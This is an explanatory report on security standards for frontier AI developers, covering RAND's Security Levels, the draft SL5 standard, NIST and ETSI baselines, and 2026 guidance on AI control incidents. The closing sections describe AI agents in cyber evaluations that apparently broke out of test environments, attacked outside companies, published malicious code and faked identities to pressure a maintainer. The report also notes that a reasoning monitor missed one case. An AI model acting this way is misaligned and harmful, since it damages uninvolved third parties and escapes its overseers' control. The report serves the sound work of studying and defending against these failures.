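# Setting security standards for frontier AI development

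## What is a security standard, and what does a frontier AI developer have to protect?

A security standard is a shared, written set of requirements for protecting systems, which someone can use to check an organisation. Banks, hospitals and government agencies have worked to such standards for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are only now getting their own. These companies hold things that criminals and foreign intelligence services want to steal or damage, and their models can now break into computer systems.

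### Standards, controls and audits

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) defines standards broadly, as rules, guidelines or characteristics in "common and repeated use" for products and related processes. It counts more than 24,000 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone. Most standards have nothing to do with security. The four kinds that matter for security are technical protocols, lists of controls, management-system standards and performance targets.

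A technical protocol fixes the format and order of the messages that two systems exchange. TLS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, is an example. Protocols need little outside enforcement, because a browser that departs too far from TLS cannot open the website.

A security standard is a list of requirements called controls, which an organisation can ignore without anything breaking that day. The *security control* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a control as a safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the information, integrity means that nobody can alter it improperly, and availability means that rightful users can reach it when they need it.

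SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, includes one called dual authorisation. It requires two people to approve certain commands or actions, which each organisation specifies, so that one corrupt or careless employee cannot do damage alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for developers who want to withstand attacks by the most capable states, keeps the control's wording and adds a requirement for operations on a model's weights (the numbers learned in training). At least one of the two people approving any such operation must hold the highest of five grades of staff clearance.

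Their draft is an overlay, a document that adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a special use. According to NIST's *overlay* entry, an overlay may be stricter or looser than the baseline it modifies. The format is convenient because a company that already follows the catalogue has to read only the differences.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its security, including who is responsible for it, how managers assess risks, and how often they review their decisions. ISO/IEC 27001 is the best-known such standard for information security. A company can in principle conform to it while accepting a risk that outsiders would find alarming, provided it assessed the risk and recorded the decision.

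A performance target specifies a result and leaves open how to achieve it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), proposes Security Levels of this kind, which grade protection by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* favours this approach, committing governments to write product rules in terms of performance rather than design wherever appropriate. But performance is hard to measure, because an inspector can see whether a door has two locks but not whether it would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

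Checking an organisation against a standard is called conformity assessment. Narayanan and colleagues explain that it includes testing, inspection, auditing, certification and accreditation. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against the requirements. For dual authorisation, an auditor would ask which commands the company listed as needing two approvals, try to run one of them with a single approval, and read the logs. Certification is a written statement that the organisation passed, and accreditation is a check on the certifiers.

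### How a habit becomes a standard, and a standard becomes law

Standards bodies such as ISO, NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft and publish formal standards by a set procedure. A de facto standard is a design that became common through market use without a standards body adopting it. A de facto standard can become a formal one. For example, the browser maker Netscape developed SSL by itself, and the IETF later took over the design, which became TLS.

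Neither is law. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, compliance with a standard is voluntary, and a document that makes compliance mandatory is a "technical regulation". But lawmakers often base technical regulations on standards. In the United States, according to O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, specialists in an industry usually settle informally on what works, a private standards organisation writes some of those practices up as a standard, and a regulation then cites the standard instead of spelling out the requirements (lawyers call this incorporation by reference). The European Union often starts with the law, passing it in general terms and leaving standards bodies to fill in the detail. Both approaches spare legislators technical decisions they are badly placed to make, but they also give influence to the companies whose employees fill the drafting committees,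 a danger that O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge.

A standard can also gain force without a new statute. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, notes in its guidance on AI systems that US federal agencies generally follow a NIST risk framework, which draws its controls from SP 800-53. SP 800-53 therefore shapes much of the government's own practice, but private AI developers are free to ignore it. NIST also says organisations "are not required" to use the overlays it is preparing for AI.

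### What there is to protect

Thiergart and colleagues list the critical assets as the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the inputs and the outputs. The systems on which developers build and test models also belong on the list, because an attacker who gets into them can reach all the other assets.

| Asset | If someone steals it | If someone sabotages it | If the developer loses access |
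|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief can run the model and strip out its safeguards | The model may misbehave on a hidden trigger | Products and internal research stop |
| Training methods | A rival saves years of research, if it has the computers to use them | False results send researchers the wrong way | Teams must rediscover what they knew |
| Training data and other inputs | A rival gains costly or private data | Planted examples teach the model a hidden flaw | The next training run waits |
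| Outputs | A rival can train an imitation on them | Customers and internal systems act on false answers | Customers lose the service |
| Development systems (code, computing clusters, passwords) | The thief gains a way to the other assets | A slow, hidden fault wastes months of computing | Training halts |

RAND called the weights the "crown jewels" because they combine everything that went into them, including data, methods and computing. Its 2024 study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that using the finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. But frontier weights are slow to copy out because they fill terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read them directly, because staff and customers can query a model without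 holding it. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Brundage concludes from this that weights are the most realistic thing to protect against states.

Training methods are much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some of the most valuable ideas in the field are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Better methods are valuable because they halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A stolen method does not give the thief a working model and is of little use without chips and engineers, but it can be used to improve every later model the thief trains. Methods can also be stolen on paper. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres, cited a Google engineer who walked out with more than 500 documents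 on chip design.

The main worry with training data is that malicious material will get in. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where an attacker can plant examples that give the model a hidden flaw, a technique called poisoning. Thiergart and colleagues' draft would have developers isolate all outside data until it passes screening, though they acknowledge that reliably detecting poisoned examples is still an unsolved research problem.

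Developers can't keep a model's outputs secret, because they sell them. Training a new model on an existing model's answers is called distillation, and Brundage sees no easy way to prevent it without making the product less useful. He adds that people sometimes overstate its effect, because the copies he had seen were still worse than the best originals. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns, however, that distilled Chinese models could undercut American developers on price.

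Sabotage of the development systems gets less public attention than theft. Thiergart argued in her talk that sabotage will matter more as models take over AI research, because a setback of weeks could then decide who leads, and a gradual fault might go unnoticed for a long time. The known lapses are more ordinary. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, recounts reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Anthropic had also exposed source code for one of its products by mistake. These incidents exposed information, code and access to a model, but not weights.

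### Who the attackers are

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with some training | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
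| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The two highest classes can also use resources that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. Insiders are in class 3 even though their budgets are far smaller than a syndicate's, because they start with access and RAND judged that stopping them takes a comparable investment.

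Resources are only part of the story. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts which methods of attack were feasible for which class, and several came out as feasible even for amateurs: exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceiving staff, leaks by former employees. These work because the defender slips up. The same experts worried most about human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and simply getting researchers to talk. (This is a small panel's judgement of what could happen, so it gives no rate at which such attacks occur.)

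The model itself is the newest kind of insider. A developer that lets a model write code and run experiments on its internal network gives it roughly the same access as an employee, and some internal models have no safeguards or have been trained to behave badly for research purposes. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the network as a distinct form of insider threat, although their first draft includes no measures specific to it. The concern is no longer hypothetical, since several developers' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026.

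### Why a developer may spend too little

If a thief uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear most of the loss. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the decision. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore buy less protection than society as a whole would want.

Invented figures can illustrate the gap. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year that someone steals its best model, and a security programme costing $300 million a year would cut that to 4%. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion. Cutting the risk by six percentage points would save the developer an average of 0.06 × $2 billion = $120 million a year, which is less than the programme costs, so the developer would decline it. Counting everyone's losses, the programme would save 0.06 × $10 billion = $600 million a year, twice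 its cost. The developer would still buy a measure that cost $50 million a year and cut the risk by three percentage points, because that would save it $60 million. On this argument, developers will invest in some security, but too little.

Courts could narrow the gap by making the developer compensate the victims. But an article in Lawfare observes that a firm cannot pay out more than it has, so in a large enough disaster the victims would bear the rest of the loss. Many victims would also be poorly placed to sue, since the heaviest losses from AI-powered cyberattacks may fall on small and foreign firms, according to *Who Pays?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. And Brundage notes that the public may never learn of a theft, so the developer would pay no compensation and suffer no damage to its reputation.

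The opposing view is that commercial secrecy already provides enough protection. Thieves want the same things the developer's business depends on, and a company will guard those without a regulator telling it to. In the invented example, the developer would buy the programme unprompted if a theft cost it more than $5 billion ($300 million divided by 0.06). Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so a theft that took just 1% off that value would cost about $8.5 billion, well above the threshold.

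This is a serious reply, but its strength depends on the thief. A rival that sells a cheap copy takes customers, so the developer has a strong reason to stop it. An intelligence service that quietly uses the weights for its own operations gives the developer less commercial reason to act, though it is the most expensive attacker to keep out. Besides requiring spending on equipment and guards, security can hinder the developer's work. Brundage stresses that restricting access slows research, and that researchers who find the rules unbearable can join a competitor. For training methods, even the direction of the externality is disputed, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard it as an open question whether the spread of general improvements harms or benefits society.

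*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts developers' defences in 2026 at roughly the level that stops criminal syndicates and insiders but not better-resourced attackers such as states. This does not settle the argument, since a developer might well stop there whether it counted only its own losses or wanted to go further and could not. In 2024, RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers.

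## What do the standards require for protecting model weights?

The SL5 Standard, the strictest draft standard for AI developers, is named after the highest security level in RAND's 2024 report and assumes the same kind of attacker. The baselines from NIST and the European standards body ETSI cover AI systems in general and are much less demanding.

### The five Security Levels

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies and compiled 38 ways to steal weights. These range from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and breaking in with guns. RAND looked for a real case of each, but kept a few without public evidence where experts thought an attack likely or knew of secret cases.

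The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker classes, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. A defence generally went into the lowest level at which attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks. Eight routes were infeasible for classes 1 to 3 but feasible for class 4 or 5, so a company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered them.

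| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them, a second factor at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, hardware login keys, penetration tests by an outside firm |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
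| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, specialised hardware at every outside connection |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes everything below it, and the cost rises quickly. At SL3 the security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL4 it has about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level hacking. RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail, because states keep stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and any single layer may contain one.

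RAND defines the highest level, SL5, more tentatively than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND also described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that uses them to rate itself SL3 is giving an informed opinion, which is much weaker than passing an audit.

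The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's SL3 benchmark is a compromise that allows 50 people to work directly with the weights on an isolated network and 20 to make copies. The upper half of the scale is therefore an educated guess, and will probably remain one because states rarely reveal which defences stopped them.

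RAND has since extended the approach to training methods, defining five parallel levels and identifying 44 routes of attack. It found that the measures at the lower levels closely match good industry practice, which most frontier developers may already follow.

### The SL5 draft and its scope

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard in March 2026 as a preliminary draft. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a web edition, updated in June, that still has the same version number.

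The draft assumes an attacker in the highest of RAND's five classes, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It is meant mainly for developers close to automating their own AI research. Such a company may get more value from using a model for internal research than from selling it to customers, which makes cutting the model off from the internet less strange.

The rules apply to "covered models", meaning those that pass a capability threshold. But each developer sets its own threshold, so a company could fully comply with the draft while exempting a model that outsiders would want it to protect.

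The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, and mostly specifies details that the catalogue leaves to each organisation. For example, the catalogue tells organisations to use access control vestibules (pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone slipping in behind an employee) at locations they choose. The overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. It adds details in this way to 43 controls across 10 of the catalogue's families.

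These 43 controls are only part of what SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to prepare, and plan to build the full version on existing US government requirements for classified systems. The draft's five parts cover the network, buildings, machines, staff and supply chain.

### The network and the weight enclave

All work on covered models takes place on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to any outside network. The network can span several sites, including city offices, over encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so an eavesdropper who exploits a flaw or hidden back door in one device still has to defeat the other.

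This network contains the weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Training the model, running it and studying its internals all happen there. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network link may directly join two enclaves.

Enclave machines run only signed code. A digital signature lets a machine check who approved a program and whether anyone has changed it since. Developers must test and sign all code before it enters the enclave, so researchers cannot experiment at a terminal inside it. This hinders the many researchers who work that way. RAND noted that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals are designed for users with full access to the weights, and even RAND's SL3 benchmark restricts that access.

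The rules are looser in the rest of the isolated network, where a covered model can write research code and have it run without full human review, in a confined environment with few privileges. The draft's main concession to productivity is to reserve the slowest procedures for code that touches the weights and let most experiments run elsewhere.

### How slow should the connection be?

The last defense against theft is a physical cap, such as a slow cable, on how fast data can leave an enclave. The cap slows a thief even if monitoring misses the attack.

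The time it takes to copy model weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to copy at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives defenders a fair chance to catch the thief.

Both speeds are illustrative, because the control sets no limit. Developers are supposed to choose one that makes theft infeasible within an acceptable time, and an appendix lists the threshold as an open question. For SL4, RAND did suggest that no more than about 5% of the size of the weights should leave in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is roughly 13 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the 1990s.

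| Speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy a tenth of it | Text that fits through, in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 31 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 31,000 |
| 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years | 400 |

The column for a tenth of the model matters because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Models still work decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and part of a large model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. On that assumption, 1 megabit per second no longer looks safe.

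The token column (which assumes four bytes per token) shows how much each limit restricts the model's legitimate output, which has to leave through the same connection. If 1,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens per second, they would exceed the megabit limit and far exceed the lower one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out on the wider network. They acknowledge that the method depends on models being much larger than the outputs a developer needs.

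The experts RAND consulted were already divided over such limits in 2024. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to normal work. Given the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different company. A developer that mostly needs short answers from a very large model can work with a slow connection, but one that runs thousands of automated researchers has much less room to slow its connection.

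The cap also doesn't protect small secrets. A megabyte of code describing a new training method would take eight seconds to send over the megabit-per-second connection.

### Buildings and chips

The draft's building rules borrow from the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The protected areas, called Red Zones, have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, sound insulation, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff cannot bring in wireless devices, and the rooms contain no cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment.

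Some of the shielding is meant to contain the radio waves that computers give off. A skilled attacker can pick these up from outside and learn what the computers are processing. Racks that hold covered models would have to weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might learn to modulate the emissions to send messages.

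The machine requirements concern AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. An ordinary host computer manages each group of accelerators, and a hacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerators' memory. Under the draft, the accelerator would control its own memory and block the host's access to it, even if an attacker had full administrative rights on the host. Weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them internally and encrypt anything sensitive before the host could access it. The chip would also run only signed code and prove cryptographically to other machines which software it had started with.

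Commercial chips do not yet meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected part of the host's processor, and manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Signing code does not fully protect the weights either, because an attacker who controls the host could run permitted operations in an order that leaks them. The draft proposes that the chip check the order of operations, or that developers bundle operations into larger units and verify that these units cannot leak the weights. It lists as unresolved whether either idea is feasible for normal workloads.

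### Staff and suppliers

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and screening for the two highest levels also includes interviews with the candidate and references. From SenL-3, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they also notify the company of their travel, and at SenL-5 they also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

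Only staff with SenL-5, the highest clearance, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Every place from which someone can use the isolated network must also be a Red Zone. Taken literally, these rules mean that any researcher who works on that network needs either SenL-5 clearance or a constant escort, although the draft describes SenL-5 as a grade for custodians of the weights. An AI company cannot escort most of its research staff, so a later version will presumably have to relax the escort rule or add an intermediate kind of zone.

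The draft's hardware measures largely apply existing NIST guidance on supply chains. Developers keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect important components, for example with X-rays. Before accepting a delivery of accelerators, they also test a sample to confirm that memory isolation works and that the chips reject unsigned software.

The developer holds outside data for automated screening in a staging area physically separate from its internal systems. Suspicious items go into quarantine, and people review all of them or a sample. The developer also records which version of the screening tool checked which data, so that it can rescreen the data when the tools improve.

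### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues single out three questions they have not resolved, one of which is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A company can search only the sources the law allows, while the assumed attacker has had decades to recruit and place agents. Thiergart and colleagues think government help may be necessary, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

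It is also unclear whether screening can ever reliably catch poisoned data. The draft requires developers to fund research into this, but for now a developer could comply with these controls and still train on poisoned data. Staging makes an attack harder and leaves a record, but it falls well short of the protection the name SL5 suggests.

The draft also considers whether developers could still train one model across several sites. Each site regularly has to send the others its proposed changes to the weights. An uncompressed set of changes contains one number for every weight, which makes it about as large as the model, so a connection slow enough to prevent theft would also be too slow for training. Transfers too large for the connection would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft suggests exchanging updates this way once a day, but calls the idea speculative. It also leaves open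 whether two or more encryption devices can secure a long-distance link against a state. If they can't, training across sites would be even harder.

The draft's building rules are based on intelligence facilities, which government agencies accredit. Under the draft, however, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would accredit the facility. The appendix raises the question of how much assurance this gives. It probably doesn't give much, because the same company would bear the cost if the facility failed accreditation.

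### Would it slow research too much?

Measures like these slow people down. Thiergart herself said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She added that official clearances take too long, that many technical staff are not US citizens, and that engineers would not move to the desert to be near a data centre. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that would affect productivity, collaboration and company culture. If a secure developer falls behind a careless one, the most valuable weights will be poorly protected.

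According to the draft, a company does not have to work this way now, but it has to decide now whether it will be able to later. A shielded building takes years to plan and construct. Chip makers must design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, so a developer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for another generation of chips. The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the draft, puts the switch at three to six months. It also warns that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

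This is a good argument for ordering chips and designing buildings early. Those steps cost money but hardly interfere with researchers' daily work, and a company that skips them cannot make up the lost time later. It is a weaker answer to the objection as a whole, because it postpones the slowdown without showing that the slowdown would be tolerable. Six months also looks optimistic, because in that time a company would have to finish vetting staff, move its training onto approved hardware and replace software that could not pass review. RAND expected that popular machine-learning platforms would fail even the SL4 review, because they depend on so much outside code.

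The draft does not estimate how much SL5 would slow research, which is the number a developer would most want. Trials could provide it. According to MATS, a research training programme, the SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. The Washington think tank IFP has recommended that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and prototype them in a government facility. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national programme to reach the top level. Until someone publishes results from such a trial, the claims that SL5 would cripple research and that good engineering can make it bearable are both guesses.

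### Baselines for ordinary organisations

NIST's overlays for AI systems also adapt SP 800-53, but for a much wider audience. According to the trade publication DHInsights, NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI (such as software that screens loan applications), single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers' practices. The overlay for developers would link controls to NIST's existing guidance on secure software development for generative AI and its draft guidance on model misuse.

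The work is at an early stage. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and then an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, with initial comments due by February 2026. In the outline, NIST assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate impact" controls in place, although it invited other suggestions (NIST, 2026). Those controls are meant for systems where a breach would do serious, but not severe or catastrophic, harm.

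ETSI's baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, also covers AI systems in general, from design to retirement. Its requirements include assessing threats, controlling access and keeping development environments separate. Where model weights are confidential, it calls for "proportionate" protection but leaves the developer to work out what is proportionate.

Neither NIST's moderate baseline nor the ETSI standard groups its requirements by type of attacker, so neither corresponds clearly to a Security Level. Their measures suit a bank or hospital that faces criminals, careless staff and misuse of its AI systems. They would also help a frontier developer, because RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that stronger measures depend on sound basic security. But meeting both would give a developer little reason to think it could keep out a determined intelligence service.

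## What do the standards say about AI models that break out of a test environment?

RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are mainly meant to protect models from attackers. In 2026, developers found that they also had to stop models from getting into other people's computers. During tests, several AI agents (systems built on a model that use tools to reach a goal, for example by running code) attacked real companies that were not part of the tests. Governments published guidance within months, all of it voluntary.

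### The incidents of 2026

The OpenAI, Anthropic and UK cases happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off the public version's safeguards to see what the model can do without them.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got past the controls isolating a test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details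 on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) adds that they reached customer environments at other AI infrastructure services. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the agents, which had not been told to target Hugging Face, had been trying to complete their evaluations.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the first three cases it found, the earliest from April:

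- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into the infrastructure of a security company.
- An internal research model compromised one company's application, but stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

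Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In September Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had discounted signs that their targets were real ("biased reasoning") and had pursued the task even when this could do harm ("recklessness"). It found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task.

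The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. No model had escaped, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. It concluded that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour and that it had been too slow to revisit an old risk judgement as models improved.

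Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance for events of this kind, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The agencies were CAISSI (the NIST centre that works on standards and testing for advanced AI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people would write "AI". Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance emphasises unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

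An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, which are meant to define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An "SI control near-miss" occurs when there is a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but none happens.

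NIST defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers a system or its information, or that breaks security rules. A control incident differs mainly in that the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine when it shouldn't may cause a control incident without any hacking, and most hacking involves no agent acting on its own.

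The Opus 4.7 case shows how the definitions apply. The first and last rows below are variations on what happened.

| What happens | Near-miss? | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test machine has an internet connection nobody intended, but the agent does not use it | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the connection breaks the developer's security policy |
| The agent looks for weaknesses in the real company's systems | No | Yes, if this is "significant" | Probably, because the company's data is in danger |
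| The agent breaks in and reaches the database | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent breaks in because a hacker planted text telling it to | No | No, because an attacker instructed it | Yes |

The second and third rows depend on the word "implicit" in the US definition. Anthropic's prompt told the model to find the flag and did not limit where it could look, so a lawyer could argue that the agent followed its instructions. That argument fails under the US definition, because any sensible reader of the task would have known that a real company was off limits. The definition also covers the UK case because of this word, since the agents there had permission to use the internet but not to deceive strangers on it.

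"Significant" is vaguer because the agencies let each organisation set its own criteria and severity scores. Two developers could classify the same event differently, and a developer that wanted to hide an incident could set a high threshold. Near-misses are even easier to overlook, though they may be the most useful events to record. Axios reported that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

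### The ten Key Practices

The practices follow an incident from preparation to public report.

Practice 1, under **Prepare**, is to design and implement technical controls. Developers should expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should give an agent only the access its task needs, state the task's limits clearly, and allow network connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should also block routes by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved, and have a way to stop an agent quickly.

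The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. Both would have been relevant in 2026. In the UK tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Axios describes an OpenAI model that, in a separate run, used material left over from earlier agent activity.

Practice 2 covers the organisation and its staff. Besides scoring severity, developers should run drills, work with independent auditors and evaluators, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. About a week before OpenAI's disclosure, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had broken in, but not which model was behind it.

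Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity. UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. The institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its three main incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

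Practices 5 and 6 cover how to respond. Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, which it could do only because it had kept the records. Practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down the activity. UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

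**Recover.** Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents run again. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests for about two months. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), UK AISI resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests.

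The reporting practices (8 to 10) are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have known about them otherwise. Public reports can also reveal incidents elsewhere, and Anthropic found its cases because it read about OpenAI's. Notifying the government is voluntary under this guidance, though some state laws require reports of serious incidents.

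### The British and Australian guidance

UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published four days before the US guidance, sets out the practices that the institute thinks frontier developers most urgently need. These practices are meant to support a government commitment to secure and suitably transparent development in general, so they are broader than the US ones, which are about managing incidents in training and testing. UK AISI considers them urgent because AI has progressed faster than several of the methods for managing its risks, and because the risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute plans to work out the details with developers and draws on its work with CAISSI, so the British and US practices will probably converge.

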